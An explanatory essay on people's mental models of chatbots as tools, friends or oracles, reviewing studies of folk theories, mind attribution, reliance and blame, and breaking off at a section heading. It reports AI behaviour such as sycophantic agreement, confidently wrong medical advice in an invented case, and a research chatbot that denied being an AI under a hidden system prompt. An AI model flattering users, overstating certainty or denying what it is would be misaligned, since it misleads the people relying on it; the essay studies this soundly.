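# How People's Beliefs About Chatbots Affect Who Is Harmed and Who Is Blamed

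## What a mental model of a chatbot is

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Nearly all widely used chatbots now run on a large language model (LLM), a system that a company has trained on an enormous quantity of text. Few users know much about how a chatbot works, but all of them have some idea of what it is, which researchers call a mental model. Most often, people think of the chatbot as a tool, a friend or an oracle. A user's mental model affects how much they rely on the chatbot's answers. When an answer harms someone, other people's mental models affect whom they blame.

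In an invented case, a 58-year-old widow named Ruth gets off an overnight coach with a sore, swollen calf. She tells a chatbot that she has probably pulled a muscle and asks how to treat it, but doesn't mention the coach journey. The chatbot replies warmly and with certainty that she has a strain, which rest and gentle stretching should settle within a week. She actually has a blood clot, and four days later part of it reaches her lungs, leaving her with some permanent breathlessness.

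Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth that she has a strain. If she holds the tool belief, she sees the chatbot as an instrument that does what its user directs. She thinks its answer is only as good as what she typed, so she may well ask again with more detail or call a pharmacist. She may also trust it the way people trust a calculator, so the tool belief doesn't guarantee care. If she holds the friend belief, she sees the chatbot as a social partner that knows or cares about her. She has talked to it most nights since her husband died, and she assumes it would have told her if it were worried. Checking would feel a little rude. If she holds the oracle belief, she sees the chatbot as an authority whose answers need little checking. She believes it has read every medical textbook, so she goes to bed without questioning the answer.

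Her brother-in-law, or a juror, then has to interpret the same facts. If he sees the chatbot as a tool, he may ask why she relied on it for a problem with her leg, or whether it was defective. If he sees it as a friend, what happened looks more like a betrayal, and he may be angry with the chatbot itself or with the company that made it so friendly. If he sees it as an oracle, what happened looks like bad professional advice, and he may ask who presented the chatbot as qualified to advise her. He may also see the chatbot differently than she did. She may have confided in it as a friend, while he thinks she misused a tool. The case shows where a belief could make a difference, but it proves nothing about how real people reason.

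### Models, theories and minds

Donald Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* describes mental models as ideas that people form by using a thing, and that let them explain it and predict what it will do. A mental model need not be accurate, and usually isn't, but it has to work well enough to act on. Norman watched people do sums on pocket calculators and found their understanding patchy. They mixed up the features of different machines, and they pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem even on calculators that needed no clearing. They also had only a limited ability to "run" their models, or work out in their heads what the machine would do. Ruth runs her model when she thinks that the chatbot would have told her if it were worried, which is a wrong prediction about how the system behaves.

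Norman's notation distinguishes the system itself, *t*; an expert's account of the system, *C(t)*; the user's mental model, *M(t)*; and a researcher's account of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. Tool, friend and oracle belong under *C(M(t))* because they are labels that researchers put on what people say and do. Ruth's actual mental model is surely messier than any of them.

A folk theory is an informal explanation, built from experience and hearsay, of why a system behaves as it does. The term overlaps with "mental model", but Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact*, distinguish the two roughly as follows. A mental model should let users work out what would happen if they typed something else. A folk theory is often incomplete but covers more, including the goals of the system's builders. For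 example, "It flatters you so that you keep paying" is a folk theory. People often resort to folk theories when they face a complex algorithm, and they sometimes hold several that conflict.

Anthropomorphism means treating or describing a non-human thing as if it were human. *On seeing human* (2007) sets out a psychological theory that people do this most when ideas about humans come readily to mind and seem to fit, when they want to understand and deal with the thing, and when they lack company. A chatbot that writes "I" brings ideas about humans to mind in everyone who reads it, and Ruth also meets the third condition because she is lonely.

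Mind attribution, a narrower idea, means crediting a system with agency (planning, intending) or experience (feeling). People seem to judge the two separately. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) used 2,399 web surveys to compare the mental capacities of thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation. Experience covered hunger, fear, pain and eight other capacities, and agency covered self-control, memory, planning, thought and three others. Respondents rated God high on agency and low on experience, which is roughly how people who hold the oracle belief see a chatbot.

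The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Their reluctance to harm a character was tied more closely to how much experience they saw in it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Only one of the thirteen characters was a machine, so these results describe how people judge minds in general, and we would need separate evidence to know whether they apply to chatbots.

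### One user, several beliefs

A person can hold more than one belief about a chatbot. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 41.4% of participants described their relationship with a chatbot in ways that fitted more than one category of use. For *Digital Companionship* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues interviewed thirty heavy users, half of ChatGPT and half of Replika, a companion chatbot (one used or designed for an ongoing personal relationship). About half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks such as help with writing, and about a third of the ChatGPT users had found emotional support in it. One father began asking ChatGPT medical questions after his son fell chronically ill, and came to confide in it as well. A woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. Many interviewees felt real closeness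 but hesitated to call the chatbot a person, a combination the researchers call bounded personhood. All of them used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, so casual users may have simpler beliefs.

The shift can happen within one conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that long conversations that start as coaching or counselling occasionally turn into companionship. Anthropic was analysing its own product, and the analysis covers what people typed, which is only indirect evidence of what they believed.

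The oracle belief is perhaps the easiest to miss. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) treats the oracle as an implicit role that a user can give a chatbot while also treating it as a companion, collaborator or tool. The paper considers only subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. Ruth's question had a right answer, but she deferred to the chatbot in the same way. She could start by using it as a tool, keep talking to it for company, and end up accepting its diagnosis on authority.

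### How a chatbot produces a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at MIT that people often count as the first chatbot. A keyword in the typed sentence triggered a rule that took the sentence apart, and another rule reassembled the pieces into a reply. Weizenbaum published the mechanism because he wanted readers to reconsider the program once they had seen how it worked. According to a much-repeated account, his secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of people's conversations with it.

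Modern chatbots have no such rulebook. The account in Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, runs roughly like this:

1. The developer trains a model on a very large body of text. Given a stretch of text, the model produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to improve those probabilities.
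2. The developer trains the same weights further, on sample answers to instructions and on the preferences of human raters, who judge which replies are more helpful, harmless or honest. This changes the model itself. People often picture it as a removable filter over a neutral core, and that is one of Lin's six misconceptions.
3. The deployer wraps the model in a product. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see, and may add web search, other tools and safety filters.
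4. When Ruth presses Enter, the product assembles one long text out of the system prompt, the conversation so far, any stored notes or retrieved documents, and her new message.
5. The model produces probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The picking usually involves some chance, so the same question can bring a different answer tomorrow.

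What users call the chatbot's memory is several things. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training text, and they don't change while Ruth chats. The assembled text works as a short-term memory with a size limit. Anything that lasts from one week to the next sits in files outside the model, and the product puts selected pieces back into the text when they seem relevant. (The company may also keep the logs and train a later model on them.)

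Lin criticizes slogans that range from "glorified autocomplete" at one extreme to "proto-agents" at the other. Researchers and policymakers can hold such folk theories as easily as lay users can. Each slogan is based on a true feature but overgeneralizes from it to explain the whole system. Much the same is true of the beliefs that a chatbot is a tool, a friend or an oracle.

The tool belief is right that the reply depends on the input, and that companies build and configure the system for a purpose. But it is wrong about who directs the system. The developer, the raters and the deployer had all shaped the reply before Ruth typed her one message. The tool belief also leaves out sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, which a tool like a thermometer doesn't have. Ruth wrote that she had probably pulled a muscle, and that guess may have influenced the answer.

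The friend belief is partly right that the chatbot "knows" Ruth. The product may well store the fact that her husband died, and later replies may draw on it. Whether it "cares" is harder to answer. Some of the warmth comes from training on the ratings of strangers who had never heard of Ruth, and the deployer can change it overnight. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back, as Manoli and colleagues recount. None of the five steps settles whether such a system has experiences. Lin states that LLMs lack consciousness, but leaves open in the same article whether they understand anything or warrant moral standing. The friend belief is a poor guide to where the warmth comes from and to whether anyone will notice that Ruth is ill, but what it implies about an inner life is neither confirmed nor refuted.

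The oracle belief is better supported than sceptics tend to allow. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. The belief is weakest in assuming that answers need little checking. Each reply is one of many the model could have given, and it can sound just as sure when it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that ancient oracles gave ambiguous answers and left visitors to interpret them, whereas LLMs give specific, confident answers, lean towards what the user already thinks, and rarely ask for missing details. In Ruth's case, a nurse would probably have asked whether she had been travelling.

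In the same trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points above doctors who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A later trial used the same cases, but the doctor and the AI assessed each one independently before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. So a good deal depends on how people use a model, and relying on it too little can hurt their results, as can relying on it too much.

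### From design to blame

The claim that beliefs about chatbots affect who is harmed and who is blamed involves a chain of five links: design and talk, belief, reliance, harm, and blame. Each link needs its own evidence. Design is what the company builds in, such as a name, a voice or a memory, and talk is what advertisers, journalists and acquaintances say about chatbots.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 470 American adults watch either a short video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale to what extent LLMs have each of forty mental capacities. The companion video modestly raised the average rating, to 2.76 compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video, which explained how LLMs generate text, did not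 lower it.

But the videos had little effect on reliance. In a follow-up, 604 people answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious LLM, and they gave the same answer as the LLM about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. The one exception was that viewers of the machine video agreed less often with replies that contradicted themselves (57% of the time, against 62% across all groups). These were trivia questions with nothing at stake, so someone asking about a swollen leg might behave quite differently.

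A chatbot's design can also directly affect how much people rely on it. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one. This effect may or may not come from a change in what people believe ChatGPT is. Using a chatbot can also change beliefs about it. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, people who had seen the companion or the tool video credited LLMs with less cognitive ability if they had already worked through the questions with the LLM's answers.

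Harm is harder to link to belief. The usual explanation is overreliance, which means depending on a chatbot more than its accuracy or fitness for the purpose warrants. But another factor may cause both the belief and the injury. For example, bereavement might lead Ruth to see the chatbot as a friend and also leave her with nobody at home to notice trouble with her breathing. Her belief would then accompany the harm without having caused it.

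The last link depends on other people's beliefs about chatbots rather than Ruth's. Blame is a judgment of fault, which they make already knowing about the injury. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to act, which may or may not follow the blame. Ruth is both the user, because she typed the question, and the victim, because she was hurt. If she had asked about her grandson's leg and he had been hurt, he would be the victim. The developer builds the model and the deployer offers it to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a pharmacy chain that runs its app on another company's model is only the deployer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Lin cites, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from the chatbot it deployed and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

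## How people work out what an algorithm or a chatbot is doing

Users see what goes into a system and what comes out, and they have to guess at the rest. They usually don't try until something surprises them, such as a close friend's post that never appeared, or a strange answer from a chatbot that gave sensible ones the day before. They think of a likely cause, and some of them test it by changing what they do and seeing whether the output changes. They may also ask a friend or read an article. Then they keep, revise or drop the theory, usually without finding out whether it was right.

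A wrong theory can last a long time if it works well enough. The Quartz article *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories” about how it works* mentions a 1986 study of what people believed about home thermostats. Some saw the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, while others saw it as a valve that sends out more heat at a higher setting. People who hold the valve theory turn the dial up too far when they are cold, but the room still gets warm, so they have little reason to question the theory.

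### Guessing at the news feed

Much of the early research concerned social media feeds, in which an algorithm chooses the posts each user sees. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend had posted a public story and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. When these 25 missed a post, they thought they had scrolled past it or hadn't logged in often enough.

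The researchers then used FeedVis, a program they had written, to show participants everything their friends had posted beside what Facebook had put in the feed. Eleven of the unaware participants discovered that they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few had thought that friends had left Facebook. Some had concluded that a friend was keeping posts from them because they weren't close. The stakes were low, but because these participants didn't know that Facebook filtered the feed, they blamed their friends for what the company had done.

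Of the fifteen participants who already knew about the filter, twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. Seven had reasoned that people post too much for Facebook to show it all. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. The aware participants used Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the unaware ones. All seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group were aware, probably because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post has reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with an algorithm to learn about it, rather than just see its output. But awareness could also lead to engagement, since people who know about a filter have more reason to play with the settings.

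Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw, for example by changing the sort order or being choosier about what they "liked". Learning about the filter had angered many of them at first, but 24 of the 30 were now at least as satisfied with the feed as before.

A later paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), reports ten folk theories about what the filter was doing, drawn from interviews with 40 Facebook users. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) recounts that some users thought Facebook tracked how much they engaged with a person, some that it balanced different types of friends or posts, and some that it chose at random. Rader and Gray (2015) asked people in a survey whether their feeds showed every post by their friends, and found similar guesses about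 relevance and popularity.

Because interviews are slow, French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, instead collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and for Twitter in a study of 3,375 people. In a second study, of 1,547 people, they used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers that tend to go together, to combine the metaphors into folk theories. They then repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people. Their method covers far more people than interviews can, but a metaphor reveals less about what someone would expect the system to do next.

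People can also have theories about a system they have never used. In February 2016, BuzzFeed News wrongly reported that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one that an algorithm would sort by relevance. DeVito and colleagues collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the #RIPTwitter protest that followed. Coders classified about 10,000 of them by hand, then used those to train software to classify the rest. Most of the theories in the tweets were vague and treated "the algorithm" as an outside force that would change Twitter. A smaller number described how it might work. Because Twitter hadn't made the change, people could base their theories only on the news report and what they knew about other platforms.

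*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) looked at how people combine what they see on a platform with what they hear about it. The researchers interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, aged 19 to 25, and asked them to arrange cards showing the factors they thought decided who saw their posts. Nearly all (89%) drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what friends or the media had told them. One participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the feed, and became sure when a boyfriend said the same thing, which he had got from a Reddit post.

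The researchers then handed out extra cards with factors from earlier studies. They judged 61% of participants to have malleable theories and 29% to have rigid ones. People with rigid theories relied mostly on their own observations, and one of them rejected every new card. Some of the other participants may have added cards out of politeness, so people outside a laboratory could well hold their theories more rigidly than these figures show. Theories can also affect people's safety. DeVito (2021) describes a user who had to rely on her theory to decide who would see her posts, when reaching the wrong audience could lead to harassment or even physical threats.

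### When the system can talk about itself

Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed people about phone voice assistants, the first talking systems that many people used. According to Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, the interviews showed a wide gap between what users expected and what the assistants could do. Practice didn't close the gap, largely because the assistants gave users so little indication of what they could and couldn't do. A Facebook user could at least compare the feed with a friend's page, but someone whose voice assistant fails can't easily tell whether it misheard the request, misinterpreted it or lacks the feature.

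Chatbots built on LLMs pose a different problem because they will answer almost any question about themselves. If Ruth asks the chatbot why it thinks she has a strain, or whether it is sure, it produces a fluent reply by the same process as every other reply. The reply may be accurate, especially where the training text or the system prompt covers the point, but it isn't guaranteed to describe the computation behind the earlier answer. Feed users had to piece together a theory from limited evidence, whereas chatbot users can get a complete one on request and may take it as an accurate account of how the system works.

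Many chatbots display a "chain of thought", the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people mistake this text for a transparent explanation. The final answer depends partly on the text, which can make answers more accurate, but several studies cited in the paper found that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Users often don't see the full text, and may instead get a summary by a smaller model or just a label such as "planning" or "evaluating". The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how many users are misled, or by how much.

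To work out what a chatbot is doing, users can draw on its own explanation, the conversation itself, and sometimes links or a list of saved memories. They usually can't see the system prompt, the details of the training, or the other replies the model might have given. If the company changes the model, users may notice only that the chatbot seems different.

How people interpret a surprise from an algorithm or chatbot depends on what they already believe. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when ChatGPT produces nonsense. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of practice with LLMs, treated it as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had acted of its own accord. They found this uncanny, and it made some of them afraid of AI in general. Participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025)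 also explained manipulative replies partly by attributing goals and motives to the chatbot.

### What chatbot users come up with

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups with laypeople about how chatbots such as ChatGPT work. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how the chatbot uses it, what the chatbot is like, and what to expect from it. They built these theories by trying things out and by comparing the chatbot to familiar objects, much as feed users had. They also interpreted industry terms such as "machine learning", which can easily mislead. Someone might reasonably think "learning" means that the model learns from them as they chat, but its weights stay fixed throughout the conversation. Participants' theories then affected how they used the chatbot.

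To study how people reason about individual answers, Degachi and colleagues asked 16 regular users of chatbot search to think aloud during four tasks, such as finding a substitute for an ingredient and identifying a mushroom. Most could give a reasonable general account, in which a company trains an LLM on data from the internet and the model produces a likely response. They had much more trouble explaining particular answers. Eleven were unclear about how the data, the model and their own question combined, and some described a "database" that the chatbot "searches" or "filters". One participant said first that the system calculates the probability of the next word, then that it finds matching resources in a database and assembles a response from them.

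The database theory is partly right, since the prototypes in this study did search the web and pass what they found to the model, GPT-4. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health often assumed the system looked information up or rephrased online sources. That is roughly true when a chatbot uses a search tool but misleading when it doesn't, and the same chatbot may search for some answers and not others within one conversation. Someone who pictures a lookup will probably assume that each statement has a source, even when the model has produced the statement from its weights alone.

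One participant noticed that answers seemed to vary with the time of day and suspected that website traffic affected their quality. This is a sensible guess, but users have hardly any way to check it because answers also vary by chance. Six participants compared the chatbot to a person, such as an entry-level assistant or a salesman. They described it as intending to please the user, which led it to oversell its abilities. This description predicts sycophancy fairly well, whether or not the chatbot has such an intention.

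Degachi and colleagues also tested whether showing more of the mechanism would help. Each participant used four interfaces, which displayed:

1. only the answer;
2. the answer with links to sources;
3. the search query as well;
4. in addition, a yes-or-no note on whether the answer was in the sources.

Participants liked the links and used them to check answers, but only three worked out from them that the chatbot was searching the web, and those three already knew that chatbots could do this. Some of the others weren't sure what the links meant because they had seen chatbots make up links before. The extra information mostly helped people who already understood the system fairly well. Average satisfaction was 5.00 out of 7 with the plainest interface, then 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 with the next three. The researchers suggest that scores fell because people became more aware of errors, but everyone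 used the interfaces in the same order, so tiredness or growing familiarity may also have affected the scores.

The participants came from the researchers' network. Most were designers or computer scientists, and nearly all who reported their education had a master's degree. If they struggled to explain an individual answer, people with less technical knowledge probably struggle too.

### A month with Day

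In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) followed people for longer and then showed them how the system worked. They built a companion chatbot named Day, and 22 adults with an average age of 24 chatted with it over an average of 26 days. The participants knew that Day was an AI, but not that the researchers had given it a conversational strategy, which changed on set dates. Under one strategy, Day dug into a topic with repeated questions, while under the other it switched topics readily and sometimes said it was bored. Eighteen participants experienced both strategies, and some attributed the change to Day having a bad day.

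Half of the participants ran their own tests. One told Day "I love you" to see whether it had human traits. Another made up a story about Spider-Man as a Confederate president, then went back to normal conversation to see if Day would question it. A third tried to get Day to make a mistake about the current year.

Asking Day directly was less informative. The researchers had instructed it to present itself as human, in a system prompt that participants couldn't see, so when a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. When Day refused a request, participants generally thought it was setting a boundary of its own. Even though Yun and colleagues had built the chatbot, they couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the model provider's default instructions or from its safety training.

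At the end, each participant had a 40-minute interview in three stages. They reread their own conversations, then read extracts from other people's, and finally saw the profile, memories and goals that the system had kept for them. The extracts led many to suspect that what had felt personal was a pattern, just as comparing friends had led Facebook users to suspect a filter. The last stage changed how all 22 participants saw their earlier conversations. One had believed that Day "learned" to avoid going deeper, but that version of Day never went deep with anyone.

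Even so, 16 of the 22 credited Day with adapting to them, and participants went on saying that it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Yun and colleagues call this pragmatic anthropomorphism, which means treating a chatbot as a social partner while remembering that it is artificial. Some of this may be only a manner of speaking. People say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that cars want things, and 13 of the participants only ever called Day "it". Although the reveal corrected some beliefs about Day, it gave participants good grounds for believing that Day adapted to them, because a second model reread each participant's whole chat history before each session and updated the profile and the goals.

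The study covers one chatbot and a small group of educated participants. They also knew researchers might read their messages, which probably encouraged some of the testing.

### Measuring a belief

Researchers disagree about how to find out what someone believes about a chatbot. Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, reviewed 48 studies from 2000 to 2023 and found that an agent's communication style, role and embodiment (such as whether it has a face or body) all influence users' mental models. But the studies' methods were inconsistent, and the field had no standard way to assess a mental model. Methods also vary across the studies of feeds and chatbots, which have used an imaginary friend's post, sets of cards, metaphors, tweets and thinking aloud. Each method may bring out a different part of what a person thinks, so it would be a mistake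 to compare the 62.5% of Facebook users who didn't know about a filter with the share of chatbot users who talk about a database.

Most of the interview studies are also small, with 16 to 40 participants. Researchers can use a sample that size to discover that a theory exists and see how someone arrives at it, but they can't tell how common it is, particularly when the participants are mostly young, educated and recruited through the researchers' contacts.

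What people say they believe may not predict what they do, either. One man in the Day study enjoyed telling the chatbot absurd stories, such as that he liked eating pencils. He knew he was talking to an AI, but he stopped because he felt he was being mean to someone. Trust is just as hard to judge from interviews. Degachi and colleagues' participants expressed a good deal of distrust and often checked answers, whereas earlier studies of AI search had found people relying on it too much. The participants may have been unusually careful people, or they may have been careful because a researcher was watching their screen. Chen and colleagues' videos changed beliefs about LLMs but hardly changed how much people relied on them. Ruth could correctly tell an interviewer that a chatbot predicts words and still feel that it would be rude to check what it told her about her leg.

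## How common the three beliefs are, and what changes them

To find out how many people hold a belief about chatbots, researchers need a large survey and a way to measure the belief. They usually measure it by collecting the metaphors people use for chatbots, asking people to rate how much of a mind a system has, or observing what people do with its answers.

Each method misses something. People choose their own metaphors, so a metaphor can reveal an idea that no questionnaire would have included, but it doesn't show how seriously they mean it. Someone who compares AI to a wise old friend may still check every answer. Mind-attribution scales let researchers compare scores across systems and years, but they are nearly useless for detecting the oracle belief, because a person can treat an encyclopedia as an authority without thinking that it plans or feels anything. Behaviour matters most for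 harm, but it has many causes. If Ruth goes to bed without questioning the answer about her leg, she may see the chatbot as an oracle, or she may be tired after a night on a coach.

### Twenty metaphors for AI

The largest collection of metaphors comes from Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*. Between May 2023 and August 2024 they recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each of twelve months, about a thousand new participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and gave a reason. The researchers discarded unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand into twenty dominant metaphors. Ten of them bear most directly on the tool, friend and oracle beliefs:

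| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% | No clear trend |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| God | 1% | Rose |

Tools, search engines and computers together make up about 26% of the answers, which is a rough share for the tool belief. The friend belief looks rare. The share for the oracle belief depends on which answers are counted. Teachers and gods make up 4%, and genies and fortune tellers bring that to 8%. Adding libraries (5%) and brains brings it to about 24%, but libraries may not fit the oracle belief, since people check what they read there.

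The wording of the question probably affected these shares. The researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which invites a mechanical answer. Ruth, for example, might well have written "a computer" even though she tells her chatbot about her day. They also asked about AI in general, so people may have had something other than a chatbot in mind. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 29% named chatbots, while 8% named robots or science fiction.

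To track changes over time, Cheng and colleagues scored each metaphor with software. They measured human-likeness by using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". For example, "He is a teacher" is more natural than "It is a teacher", so calling AI a teacher counted as a human-like metaphor. They measured warmth by how close an answer was in meaning to words such as "friendly". Over the period, the score for human-likeness rose by 34% and the score for warmth by 41%, while the score for competence fell by 8% even though the models were improving.

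These scores are crude for individual answers. The software rated "Shoddy thief" as warm and gave a cold rating to an answer that compared AI to a friend who can never get up and leave. Such errors may average out over thousands of answers. The shift towards friends, teachers and assistants doesn't depend on the warmth scores, because it also appears in the metaphors themselves. But the researchers recruited different people each month, so they can't tell whether anyone changed their mind.

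People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent trusted it more. Those who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it much less. Demographics, date and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%, leaving most of it unexplained. Participants gave their metaphor just before answering the questions about trust, so calling AI a thief may itself have made some of them less trusting.

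The differences between groups don't follow a simple pattern:

- Women and non-binary people used more human-like metaphors than men, but trusted AI less. They were more likely to mention robots and genies, while men more often mentioned teachers, search engines and computers.
- Non-white participants used warmer, more competent and more human-like metaphors than white participants, and trusted AI more. Genies and gods were more common among them, and search engines among white participants.
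- Participants over about 38 trusted AI more than younger ones and were more likely to call it a friend, but their metaphors were less competent.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that groups who use more human-like metaphors are at higher risk of overreliance. The result for women doesn't fit this idea well, because they used more human-like metaphors but trusted AI less. A human-like metaphor, such as a genie, doesn't have to imply trust. The study didn't measure reliance, so it can't show which groups depend on AI too much.

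### How much mind people see in a chatbot

Mind-attribution scales suggest a much weaker belief that AI systems have minds. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate fourteen AI systems and twelve other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw thirteen of the 26, each with a picture and a two-sentence description, and rated the agency and experience of each from 0 to 100.

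Participants rated the three chatbots in the study (ChatGPT, Replika and the mental-health chatbot Wysa) about equally on agency. They rated all three below a Tesla with Full Self-Driving, the humanoid robot Sophia and two game-playing programs. One of those programs, Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AIs at 39, compared with 94 for an adult human. Scores for experience were lower. Participants rated ChatGPT no more capable of pain or pleasure than a rock. They rated Replika slightly higher, and Jennie, a robot puppy, highest of the AIs at 17.

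Participants were more willing to hold these systems morally responsible than to attribute minds to them. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat on a scale that combined how wrong it would be for the system to harm someone with how much responsibility it would deserve. Replika and Wysa scored higher than ChatGPT, even though participants did not see them as more able to plan. The descriptions of the systems may have contributed, since they mentioned empathic conversation for Replika and Wysa but not for ChatGPT.

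An average can hide a minority who think very differently. If one person in ten gave ChatGPT 60 out of 100 for feeling pain and everyone else gave it 0, the average would be 6, about what the participants gave a Roomba vacuum cleaner. Surveys that ask a yes-or-no question suggest such a minority exists. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) surveyed representative samples of Americans in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient, which the survey defined as being able to have positive and negative experiences, and 20% believed that at least some existing AI was.

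*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults for probabilities instead. In May 2024, the median member of the public saw a 5% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by the end of that year, and a 30% chance by 2034. The researchers' medians were 1% and 25%. The public was a little more inclined than the researchers to see experience in current systems, but the typical person in both groups thought it unlikely. Chatbots have changed a great deal since both surveys, and public opinion may have changed with them.

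Ladak and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, as did Chen and colleagues for their experiments with videos about LLMs. Researchers can match a Prolific sample to the population on age, sex and ethnicity, but its members are still people who do paid studies on a website. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the sentience survey's questions from two 2024 samples, one nationally representative and one from Prolific. The answers differed substantially, although the Prolific sample matched census figures closely on age and sex, and the paper concludes that researchers can't readily substitute one for the other. The precise shares in the metaphor study and ratings of ChatGPT therefore deserve some caution. Comparisons within one sample, such as ChatGPT against Replika, are probably safer.

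### What people do with the answers

Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed American adults in May 2026. Of those who used LLMs, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. Many users therefore worry about their own reliance, but these figures don't measure how many rely too much, because people who trust a wrong answer usually don't know it was wrong.

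Surveys can differ even on how many people use chatbots. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of adults had used an LLM in the past week, whereas about half of the adults in the Pew Research Center survey three months earlier said they didn't use AI chatbots at all. Growth in use may explain some of the gap, but differences in wording and sampling are more likely reasons for its size.

An experiment can measure reliance more directly. In Chen and colleagues' trivia experiment, each participant saw eight answers from a fictitious LLM named Theta, including one about whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of the answers were wrong, and half had explanations that contradicted themselves.

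Participants agreed with Theta 71% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Contradictions had a much larger effect, with agreement at 85% when the explanation was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Participants judged the answers by their consistency. That is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the subject, but it fails when an answer is consistent and false, as Ruth's was.

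However, high agreement in this experiment isn't good evidence of the oracle belief. The researchers chose questions that few people could answer, so participants who ignored Theta would mostly have been guessing. Even someone who thinks a source is barely better than chance should follow it when they have no other information.

### Changing the belief by changing the description

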